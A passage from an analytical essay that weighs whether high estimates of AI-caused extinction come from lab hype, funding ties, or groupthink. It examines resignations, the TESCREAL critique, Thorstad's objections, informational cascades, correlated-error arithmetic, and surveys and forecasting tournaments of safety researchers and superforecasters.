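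MIRI, where Soares is president, now campaigns for a worldwide halt. Its researchers set out the terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Those rules would hurt start-ups, but they would also stop OpenAI and Anthropic from training their next models, so it is hard to see how a lab could profit from them.

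Scher and colleagues also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Campaigners therefore don't need a very high estimate to make their case, though a higher one presumably helps them recruit.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, wants an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan would spread power over AI among more companies and countries. A lab hoping to use regulation to keep out competitors would want that power held by fewer companies.

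### Kokotajlo's refusal

According to a New York Times article carried by NZ Herald in June 2024, Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his job included forecasting AI progress. In an earlier job at a safety organization, he had predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050, but by 2024 he thought there was a 50% chance it would arrive by 2027. He told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree but not much changed, and Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024.

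Daniel Kokotajlo told Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, that he had been thinking about AI for about a decade. GPT-3 convinced him in 2020 that AI would probably transform the world in his lifetime. OpenAI's publicity didn't make him afraid of AI. He also said he might be wrong about all of it.

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize it. Employees who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused and said he was prepared to forfeit all of his equity, which he valued at roughly $1.7 million. In comments on a forum post by simeon_c, he estimated it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. On those figures, losing it would have left the family with about $300,000 at most.

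Kokotajlo doesn't seem to have lost his equity. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI wrote to former employees in May 2024, after Vox revealed the terms, that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, even if they had not signed. Some later accounts leave this out. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, for example, said in 2025 that his refusal "meant giving up millions of dollars in equity". Alexander more carefully writes that it could have cost him $2 million, a figure TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* also gives.

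Kokotajlo's refusal is still good evidence that he was sincere, because what matters is how much he expected to lose. If he thought there was an even chance that OpenAI would take his equity, he accepted an expected loss of about $850,000. He doesn't seem to have been planning a publicity campaign. He wrote in the forum comments that he wanted to stay free to criticize OpenAI, wasn't sure yet what he would say, and was a bit scared of media attention.

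In the post, simeon_c suggested that people who fund AI safety work should reward Kokotajlo, partly to encourage others. That would make later resignations weaker evidence of worry, because if donors usually repaid people who gave up their equity, someone who wasn't very worried could afford to do it too.

Reports of Kokotajlo's estimate differ. The Times reported that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, which includes disasters that some people survive. Alexander reports a higher figure, about 80%, for the narrower outcome of AI killing everyone. Kokotajlo may have become more worried since 2024, but Alexander doesn't date the estimate or quote him directly, so the table uses the older figure.

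OpenAI's agreements also make it harder to know what other former employees thought. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted only seven people who had publicly reported that the terms didn't apply to them. Before OpenAI dropped the terms, former employees who were worried about the company had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, so a former employee's silence in those years is poor evidence that they weren't worried.

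### What Coxon gave up

Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, and that employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest. He could have waited two more months, so money was probably not his main concern. Alexander thinks Coxon gave up millions of dollars, but nobody has published the amount.

Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, which The Daily Wire argued raised the possibility of a marketing stunt. But he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, and wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. Neither statement seems likely to raise the value of his shares.

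The Daily Wire also suspected that Coxon had help. Officers of three advocacy groups shared his post within 15 minutes, and all three groups or their affiliates had received money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype and early investor in Anthropic. Coxon told Fox News that he had not coordinated with any third party. People who follow one another online can react quickly without a plan. If the groups did know in advance, that would suggest a campaign by safety advocates rather than by Anthropic. Tallinn was funding work on existential risk years before Anthropic existed.

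Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which someone trying only to cause alarm would probably have left out. He was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He has given no probability of his own, so his resignation supports the claim that the fear is sincere but does not add another high estimate.

### Christiano returns to OpenAI

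Alexander lists Christiano among the experts who left the labs and kept warning about AI. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on alignment. But Axios reported that he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026, five weeks before Alexander published his essay.

Alexander also quotes Christiano as giving a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. A more detailed breakdown that Christiano published in April 2023 suggests that "doom" here covers more than extinction. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%. The figure closest to 50% was 46%, for humanity irreversibly messing up its future in some way during those ten years, which includes many outcomes that people could survive.

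Joining OpenAI's board doesn't make Christiano insincere, since a person who fears superintelligence might reasonably want a vote on what the company does. But he now shares responsibility for the company, so we can no longer use his views to check whether outsiders are as worried as insiders. His statements from 2023 are better evidence because he was working outside the labs then.

### Irving's coin flip

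Irving is a better test because he has no obvious reason to make ChatGPT or Claude look powerful. After working at OpenAI and DeepMind, he became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that doesn't sell AI models. He is now chief scientist at an organization called Resolution, and he wants AI development to pause.

Irving's estimate is much weaker evidence than his career. He says that he isn't claiming precision, and that he chose 50% to show that several fundamental debates about AI remain unresolved. But being unsure doesn't necessarily imply 50%. Suppose there are three independent open questions, each equally likely to have a good or bad answer. The chance that people die is 12.5% if all three answers must be bad, and 87.5% if one bad answer is enough. Checking Irving's estimate requires knowing which of these cases the danger resembles more.

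### How independent are they?

These people have often worked together. Amodei and Christiano were OpenAI's entire safety team in mid-2017, according to an interview that Alexander quotes. In 2018, they and Irving wrote a paper about using debates between AI systems to help people judge the systems' answers. Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in which AI may kill everyone, with several co-authors, including Alexander and Thomas Larsen, who used to work at MIRI. Alexander now cites Kokotajlo as evidence that experts outside the labs are worried.

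People who have read the same essays and discussed them with one another don't give independent estimates, though each may have thought hard about the danger. Colleagues can still disagree, as Amodei and Yudkowsky did in 2013.

The labs' critics also have financial ties to the labs. The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. According to the researcher quoted in The Daily Wire, the fund advised Tallinn to give the group more than $2.5 million from 2024 onwards. An investor in Anthropic therefore helps pay for a group that wants to slow Anthropic down. This would be an odd way to sell Claude, but it makes sense if Tallinn invests in companies and funds charities out of the same worry about AI.

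Nonprofit salaries and book sales are financial interests too. A donor who fears extinction is unlikely to keep paying researchers who conclude that the risk is tiny, and Yudkowsky and Soares have written a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Money is a poor explanation for why someone like Kokotajlo would leave a lab, since labs generally pay much better, but it could help explain why people who already work at safety nonprofits don't lower their estimates. Skeptics have similar incentives. Bender co-wrote *The AI Con* and Narayanan co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, and both would be embarrassed if AI turned out to be as powerful as the labs say.

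### Lab critics who reject high estimates

Gebru also took a risk by criticizing her employer, but she came to the opposite view from Kokotajlo about extinction. In December 2020 she lost her job as co-leader of Google's ethical AI team in a dispute over a paper she had written with Bender and others about the dangers of large language models. (She says Google fired her; Google said she had resigned.) She thinks talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is already hurting.

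Bender has long argued that language models produce plausible text without understanding it, and she regards fear of a superintelligent successor as fantasy. Her position is harder to defend now that AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems and broken into other companies' servers. But even a system far more capable than Bender expected could still be very unlikely to kill everyone.

Klainerman accepts that many of the new mathematical results are correct, but he doubts that AI can keep improving itself without human help, which many extinction scenarios require. AI systems have improved parts of their own software, he says, but that is very different from a self-sustaining process. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of the components but can't combine them into a living cell. He also doubts that training a system to do well on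 set objectives will ever produce a new scientific framework such as general relativity. These are serious objections to runaway self-improvement, but they are weaker against a danger that grows while people are still helping to improve the machines, or one that needs only existing science.

In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026) says the warnings are too vague to assess. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. For extinction, the value exposed is enormous, but he says people name the hazard only as "AI", which covers many different things. He notes that the warnings came just before large share sales, but accepts that such fears were among the founders' original motives.

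In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. We can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from old craters and known orbits, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the chance. They conclude that the estimates are guesses. If that is right, we should distrust estimates below 1% as much as Kokotajlo's 70%.

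### Jobs and backgrounds

These skeptics have no more reason than Irving to help the labs, so opposition to the labs doesn't predict who gives a high estimate. Ties to the safety community are a better predictor.

| | Works for or leads a large AI or technology company | Critic or outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to the safety community | Hubinger: more than 10%. Amodei: 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Irving: 50%. Kokotajlo: 70%. Yudkowsky and Soares: extinction if anyone builds superintelligence |
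| No close ties | Zuckerberg, Huang and Nadella have played down the danger | Gebru, Bender, Narayanan and Klainerman reject high estimates |

The estimates differ more between rows than between columns, and the highest are in the right column. If company interests produced the warnings, the columns should differ most, with the high estimates on the left. The actual pattern is strong evidence that hype and capture don't explain why people believe in the danger, though labs could still profit from a fear they didn't invent.

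This pattern would appear if the groupthink claim were true, but also if the safety community were right, since people tend to join it once the arguments convince them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are important exceptions to the pattern. They came from mainstream computer science, and all three are worried about extinction.

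## How could a small community arrive at estimates that are too high?

Karpf thinks people with ties to the safety community give high estimates because they have absorbed the same assumptions. Two days after Coxon resigned, he granted that lab staff are sincere, but "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them". In his view, practically everyone in AI safety is also a rationalist, and rationalists have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. Their careers, fortunes and even love lives are tied to the community, so a member who stopped believing would have a lot to lose. He compares rationalism's place in Silicon Valley to Scientology's in Hollywood.

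Karpf overstates some of this. Hinton, Bengio and Russell did not come out of the rationalist community. He also says that rationalists don't want governments to regulate AI, which is hard to reconcile with MIRI's proposed treaty or with Amodei's request that officials be able to block his own company's models. But his main argument doesn't depend on either point.

To support the groupthink claim, a critic has to show that members of the safety community have influenced one another and that this influence pushed their estimates above what the evidence supports. The second part is necessary because people who copy one another can copy a correct answer.

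### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the shared assumptions much further back. In a 2024 paper, they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their natural limits, singularitarians expect machine intelligence to far surpass ours, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

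Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes the argument that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism and that the other movements are closely connected to it. In this account, many people belong to several of the movements at once, and the movements share something like a religious story about the end of the world, in which AGI brings either paradise or doom. A page of the same title from DAIR, Gebru's own institute, adds that the eugenicists' racism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

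The community's intellectual ancestry is poor evidence about the size of the risk, because people with objectionable views can still have correct ideas. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the idea of statistical correlation, which is sound. The overlapping membership matters more because it gives the assumptions a way to spread.

But the TESCREAL critique doesn't explain high estimates very well. Gebru and Torres count Marc Andreessen among the TESCREAL billionaires, yet he dismisses the danger and has paid for a campaign against strict regulation. Torres has written that effective altruists and the accelerationists, who want to build AI as fast as possible, have "more or less identical" visions of the future. If the same beliefs lead some people to expect doom and others paradise, those beliefs may explain why both groups expect superintelligence, but not why anyone puts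 the risk at 50% rather than 1%.

### Thorstad's complaint about evidence

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is a more sympathetic critic. He shares many of the effective altruists' moral views and used to work at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which studied questions important to the movement. In his blog series "Exaggerating the risks", he examines what supports published estimates of existential risk. The series had 17 parts as of *Blog update* (Thorstad, 2024), including four on climate change, three on a report about power-seeking AI and nine on biological threats such as engineered pandemics.

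In his climate posts, Thorstad argues that the philosopher Toby Ord gave too little support for his estimate, and that no credible science supports a large existential risk from climate change in the near term. He concludes that such estimates can be too high by a factor of ten or more, and that the evidence behind them is sometimes very slim. Thorstad went looking for exaggerated estimates, so his examples can't show how common exaggeration is. A bad estimate for climate change doesn't mean that estimates for AI are also bad, but it is a reason to check how people reached them.

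Thorstad's academic papers deal with AI more directly. In one, he argues that the case for an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving machines quickly become vastly cleverer than people, rests on weak assumptions about growth. Amodei says AI has since begun to speed up its own development, but that is still far from the explosion Thorstad doubts. In another, he examines theorems meant to show that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power, because power is useful for almost anything. He thinks the theorems don't show this. If he is right, AI might still seek power, but anyone who took the theorems as proof should be less confident that it will.

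Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, criticizes what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit, in which someone gives a dramatic claim about the future a chance of, say, 1% without offering new evidence, then argues that 1% is enough to justify acting. Thorstad replies that people can invent any number of dramatic claims, most of which contradict one another, so most must have tiny probabilities. As an example, he imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he might well put its probability below 10^-100.

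The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes, replied that he was only explaining how expected value works and that his numbers were illustrations. Thorstad's point still applies when people ask AI skeptics, as they often do, "Can you really be 99% sure that it's safe?" A skeptic who can't say yes seems to have conceded a 1% risk, but an estimate of 1% needs reasons just as an estimate of 50% does. Many people who fear AI do give reasons, so the objection applies only to those who don't.

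### Groupthink as Janis described it

The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the word "groupthink" in 1972 to describe what happens when members of a close-knit group want unanimity so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. They keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on anyone who dissents, and mistake silence for agreement. Many people agreeing is not enough to meet this definition. Janis's best-known example is the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that President Kennedy's advisers approved in 1961. One of them, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, thought the plan was a mistake but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it.

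Some of this could happen in the safety community. A researcher in Berkeley who puts the risk at 0.1% might well keep quiet at a dinner where everyone else is discussing how to survive. But Janis was describing small groups that had to make a decision together, and the safety community is thousands of people, many of whom argue in public. Psychologists who later tested his theory found only mixed support for it.

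Janis's theory of groupthink fits the labs' confidence better than their fear. He thought that groups caught in groupthink felt invulnerable, and Kennedy's advisers went wrong by underestimating the danger. The closest equivalent in AI would be executives who persuade one another that they can build superintelligence safely.

### Deference to a few people

Members of the community have written a good deal about their habit of deferring to others. Joey (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, says that effective altruism has a "pretty strong deference culture" and thinks this makes sense, because many people joined after reading about organizations like GiveWell, which evaluates charities full time so that donors don't have to. Joey often talks to highly involved members who still rely on others' judgement about which cause to work on or what career to choose, without having investigated the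 question themselves. Other members reply that academics and environmentalists defer more.

Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics (Part 1)*, worries that people trust the movement's celebrities too much, so that weak claims go unchallenged and opinions converge too early. He singles out Yudkowsky, accusing him of a history of "bombastic and inaccurate predictions". The movement argues about this openly. On the Effective Altruism Forum, bmg's post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* drew 194 comments, and LessWrong has a post called *Dangers of deference*. People can know about a bias and still have it, but such open argument doesn't fit Karpf's comparison with Scientology.

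Deference does the most damage when people don't mention it. Suppose Ann studies the arguments for a month and settles on 10%. Bob trusts Ann, so he says 10% too. Cathy hears 10% from both of them and adopts it. Dan hears three people agree, and he may reasonably become more confident than Ann was. If Bob and Cathy had said where they got their number, Dan would have known that only Ann had studied the arguments.

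### When sensible people copy one another

Copying can mislead a crowd even if everyone in it is rational and nobody cares about fitting in. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper she is reviewing. She can't judge its quality perfectly, so she should lean a little towards rejecting it too. A referee at a third journal who hears of both rejections has even more reason to reject it. An informational cascade begins once it makes sense for people to follow those before them regardless of their own information.

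Their model applies to any yes-or-no question. Suppose people decide one after another whether AI is a serious danger. Each has studied the matter privately and reached a conclusion with a two-in-three chance of being right. Each can see what the earlier people decided, but not why.

The first person announces her own conclusion. If the second person's conclusion matches it, he announces the same thing. If it doesn't, the two conclusions cancel out and he tosses a coin to decide which to announce. Once the first two have announced the same answer, the third should join them even if her own study points the other way, because their answers together outweigh hers. Everyone after her is in the same position, so nobody's private study makes any difference from then on. If the first two announce different answers, the third person announces her own conclusion, as the first did.

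| After two people | How it can happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The crowd settles on the right answer | Both studied correctly (4/9), or only the first did and the coin favoured her answer (1/9) | 5/9 |
| The crowd settles on the wrong answer | Both studied wrongly (1/9), or only the first did and the coin favoured her answer (1/9) | 2/9 |
| They disagree and the process starts again | Their studies differed and the coin favoured the second person's own conclusion | 2/9 |

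The chance that the crowd eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore 2/9 ÷ (5/9 + 2/9), which is 2/7 or about 29%. One person working alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so a crowd of a thousand does hardly better. If 101 people had instead voted on their private conclusions, the majority would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times. Cascades also start quickly, since the chance that ten people decide without setting one off is about 1 in 1,800.

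Unlike the people in this model, members of the safety community publish their reasons, often at great length. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when people can see one another's information, a long enough run of contrary findings will change the crowd's mind. An estimate like 10% also gives others more information than a yes or a no. A cascade is most likely among people who notice who has signed a statement or taken a job in AI safety but don't read the arguments.

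Cascades are also fragile. They rest on what a few people thought early on, so a small amount of new public evidence can overturn them. Fear of AI has lasted in the safety community for well over a decade despite plenty of criticism, so a cascade is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Something else, such as careers that depend on the belief, would also have to sustain the fear.

### Who joins and who stays

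A community can have a high average estimate even if its members never influence one another, because worried people may be more likely to join. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments separately. Of these, 900 put the risk at 1% and 100 put it at 20%, so the average is 2.9%. Half of the worried people then go to work on AI safety, along with ten of the others who find it interesting. The average estimate among these 60 people is almost 17%. A journalist who asks only people in the field will hear a figure nearly six times as high as the average among everyone who studied the question, even though nobody has changed their mind.

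The field's average would be high whether or not the 100 worried people had understood something that the 900 missed.

The choice of problem can introduce a similar bias. Effective altruists compare many possible dangers and concentrate on those that look worst. If the estimates contain errors, the danger ranked worst is likely to rank there partly because someone overestimated it. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and it is strongest where the estimates are most uncertain.

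On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel observed that the community tends to worry more about existential risks that are harder to analyse. People who first hear of a strange new danger may reasonably give it something like a 10% chance of ending very badly. For asteroids, that estimate falls when astronomers track the large ones and find that none is about to hit us. Nobody has been able to do the same for superintelligence, so the first guess remains. Thorstad calls the drift towards such dangers a "regression to the inscrutable". The drift can be reasonable, because people who can't yet rule out a danger have a reason to keep worrying about it. But it does mean that the community ranks AI as the top risk partly because the danger is so hard to check.

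### Money and jobs

Effective altruism relies increasingly on a few billionaire donors, according to Thorstad, who in 2023 described how such money can distort research. It buys prestige, for example through institutes at Oxford and Cambridge or $100,000 in prizes for papers at a single conference symposium. It also draws scholars to existential risk who would rather study something else. And it can bias the opinions researchers publish, even if nobody is dishonest, because donors look for work that makes sense to them, and alarming papers will make more sense to a donor who fears AI.

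The number of funders matters as much as the amount they give. In a field with fifty funders who disagree about the risk, a researcher who concludes that it is tiny can find another funder. If three funders pay for nearly everything and all three are worried, that researcher may have to leave the field, and the average estimate among those who remain will rise.

Thorstad's own funding is a partial counterexample. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Tallinn on his donations, paid for his skeptical paper on the power-seeking theorems. A funder that wanted only alarming results would not have made that grant, though one grant doesn't prove that the fund is even-handed. Money also can't explain how the fear began, because Yudkowsky was writing about extinction long before there were billions of dollars to spend on preventing it.

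### Reading the same few books

*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* is by someone who spent about a decade believing that AI was humanity's greatest threat. The writer had read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, when it came out and adopted its picture "almost by default". Reading the physicist David Deutsch later changed the writer's mind. Someone who moves from Bostrom's view to Deutsch's has weighed at least two sides, but many readers stop at the first book that convinces them.

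Thorstad adds that effective altruists often publish on blogs and forums without independent review and tend to cite one another's posts. A reader who follows these citations may find several authors who agree and not notice that they all rely on the same chapter.

An error in a shared text can have a large effect because arguments for extinction usually have several steps. Suppose the argument in a popular book has five steps, and readers give each a 60% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are. Multiplying these gives about 8%. If the correct probability for one step is only 6%, the answer should be about 0.8%. Every reader who accepted the book's treatment of that step will have an estimate ten times too high, however carefully they thought about the other four.

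Statisticians have a formula for how much a set of overlapping opinions is worth. Let n be the number of people and r the correlation between their errors, where 0 means that one person's mistake tells us nothing about another's and 1 means that they all make the same mistake. Then the average of their opinions is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

**effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

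If 59 people give estimates and their errors correlate at 0.5, the effective number of independent estimates is 59 ÷ (1 + 58 × 0.5), or about two. Asking more people barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is two in this case.

| Correlation between errors | 59 opinions count as | A million opinions count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,000,000 |
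| 0.1 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Nobody knows the value of r for extinction estimates, because measuring it would require knowing how wrong each person was. But the table shows that even a modest correlation makes a long list of worried experts much weaker evidence than it seems.

The formula can also understate the group's error, because it assumes that individual errors are as likely to be too low as too high. If a factory sets 59 thermometers to read three degrees too high, averaging their readings will smooth out small differences between them, but the result will still be three degrees too high.

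Suppose the evidence supports a 5% risk of extinction from AI, but a mistaken assumption that everyone shares adds ten percentage points to their estimates. Each person also makes individual errors, typically of ten points in either direction. Averaging 100 people's estimates shrinks the individual errors to about one point, and averaging 10,000 shrinks them to a tenth of a point, but the shared error stays at ten points. Surveying more people would therefore bring the average closer to 15% and make us more confident in the wrong number.

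### Don't other groups do the same?

Every research field has standard texts and main funders, so sharing them is not enough to discredit a community. Nearly all climate scientists learned from similar textbooks, and governments pay for most of their work, but that is a bad reason to reject what they say about warming.

Climate scientists, however, can check their models against later temperatures, while people who estimate the risk of extinction get no such correction. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this isn't the forecasters' fault, because by the time there is concrete evidence it may be too late. Still, without that correction, an error the safety community shares could last for decades, as could an error that makes people too calm.

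Deference is often sensible too, even though a follower's estimate gives the rest of us no extra evidence. Someone who has spent an afternoon on AI risk will probably do better to copy a careful person who has spent ten years on it than to trust their own first impression. *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* describes how its writer used to wonder whether the movement's main ideas had spread because they were accurate or just catchy. After getting to know the movement's leaders and going to work for Forethought, a research organization, the writer was very impressed by how they make decisions. Insiders can see how carefully a group reasons in a way that outsiders can't, but people who find a group's thinking impressive are also more likely to take jobs in it.

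Most of these mechanisms make estimates similar without making them high. A community whose founders had put the risk at 0.1% could have passed on that estimate just as well, through the same kinds of books and admired people. Selection and worried donors do push estimates upwards, so a critic who wants to show that the estimates are too high, and not just that members copy one another, should focus on those two mechanisms.

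The same mechanisms can hold estimates down among people who dismiss the risk. An engineer whose chief executive laughs at the idea of an AI takeover has colleagues to impress and company shares to protect, which are both reasons to dismiss it too. Professors whose own teachers mocked the subject may be deferring to them without having read the arguments. People who think the question is silly rarely study it, so there are few careful skeptics like Thorstad, and others may repeat their conclusions without checking their work. In the cascade model, a group facing a real danger has a two-in-seven chance of wrongly agreeing that it is safe, the same as a safe group's chance of wrongly agreeing that it is in danger.

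## Do the safety community's estimates show signs of groupthink?

If the groupthink claim is right, the safety community's extinction estimates should be close together, near those of a few admired people, and higher than those of outsiders who know the same arguments. They should also fall when members have to defend them to skeptics. There is some evidence on each point, though much of it comes from small, self-selected groups.

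### Fifty-nine people at a summit

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a small event for leading figures in the field, the Summit on Existential Security. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, but the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

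A group that demanded unanimity, as in Janis's theory, would not usually disagree this much. But some of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the question. One person put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and that this might not make the future bad. Another counted a future as disempowerment only if few or none of our values survived. The question also didn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. The attendees may therefore agree about AI either more or less than their estimates suggest.

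Nobody put the risk below 5%. People who put it at 0.1% rarely attend summits on existential security, so the lack of lower answers probably reflects who attended rather than what the evidence supports.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, complained that the summit worked like an echo chamber. By his account, the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, told them to read memos by some of that circle's most central people, polled them, and then reported that the leaders of the field agreed. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. As an example, he cited the survey's clearest result, that 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power. Several widely read memos had recommended that work.

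One of the organisers replied that an event about existential risk could fairly invite people who worry about it. The organisers had picked out some memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. The organiser also thought that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, but didn't have full data to show it. These last two points are a reasonable defence of the memos, but they don't answer the complaint about invitations. Another commenter suggested that a better test of diversity was whether the organisers had invited the fiercest critics of the consensus.

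Kulveit's objection weakens the results about priorities more than those about risk. Even if the organisers chose people who already agreed, their risk estimates still ranged from 5% to 95%, so the selection can't have produced a common number, though it may well have raised the average.

### Do members copy their leaders?

In May 2021 an employee of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. This outcome is broader than extinction and the question set no deadline, so we can't tell from the two surveys whether the community has become more worried. But the answers were already far apart in 2021, and another five years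 of reading one another's work doesn't seem to have brought members' estimates closer together.

The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave a median estimate of 70%, compared with 26% for those who named another employer. So most of the community was not copying Yudkowsky, its best-known pessimist. MIRI's staff may have copied him, or MIRI may hire people who already agree with him.

The survey's author predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organizations would put the chance of disaster from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 (58%) who answered a similar question did. He overestimated how many of his colleagues shared his worry, as people in a bubble tend to do. But the disagreement he missed is evidence against conformity.

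Results also varied between surveys. Another survey from about the same time, with 75 respondents from some of the same organizations, found a median estimate of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. A much smaller share of its respondents came from MIRI. It also offered a list of possible answers, 14 of them below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

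Some members of the safety community do seem to adjust their estimates to suit the people around them, but in most of the examples they lower them. One person recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% in a survey when they expected respected colleagues to say 10%. They gave their real estimate anyway, but had noticed themselves giving lower figures in conversation with people who might be put off by a high one. A participant in a 2022 forecasting tournament, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated Toby Ord's 10% as the "doomer" position and hadn't wanted to seem even crazier. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that people can be reluctant to give a higher estimate than someone they admire.

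### A tournament that changed few minds

That tournament allows a better comparison between insiders and outsiders. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the tournament brought together 89 specialists in various threats to humanity and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. From June to October 2022 they made forecasts, explained them, and tried to persuade one another in teams. Because nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' forecasts well.

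The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

The specialists were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of all the experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to figures that commenters took from the full report. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A busy researcher who thinks extinction is a silly topic has little reason to spend months debating it.

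*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion moved neither side much. The organisers think this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was. That mistake is some of the best evidence for groupthink, because people who mostly talk to one another would make it. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recount how one participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted that after so much time on LessWrong he had "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent progress in AI was hype, and so was unprepared to argue with them.

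The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because most forecasts in the tournament were low. Anyone who assumed that others thought like them would have predicted those forecasts better if their own estimate was low.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports that both the specialists and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four measures of AI progress, the specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by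 then, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

These mistakes weaken the case for trusting the superforecasters, because many of them had suspected that AI was overhyped. When the organisers asked the group to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100, but only to about 1%, still well below the specialists' 3%.

Across all 38 questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions, which covered the next three years, and their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use the scores to decide whose extinction estimate to believe.

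### Eight weeks with the other side

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments. In April and May 2023 the same institute ran a follow-up study with 22 people. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were worried about AI, and many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that also paid for the study.

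The skeptics read material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Both sides debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarize that person's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

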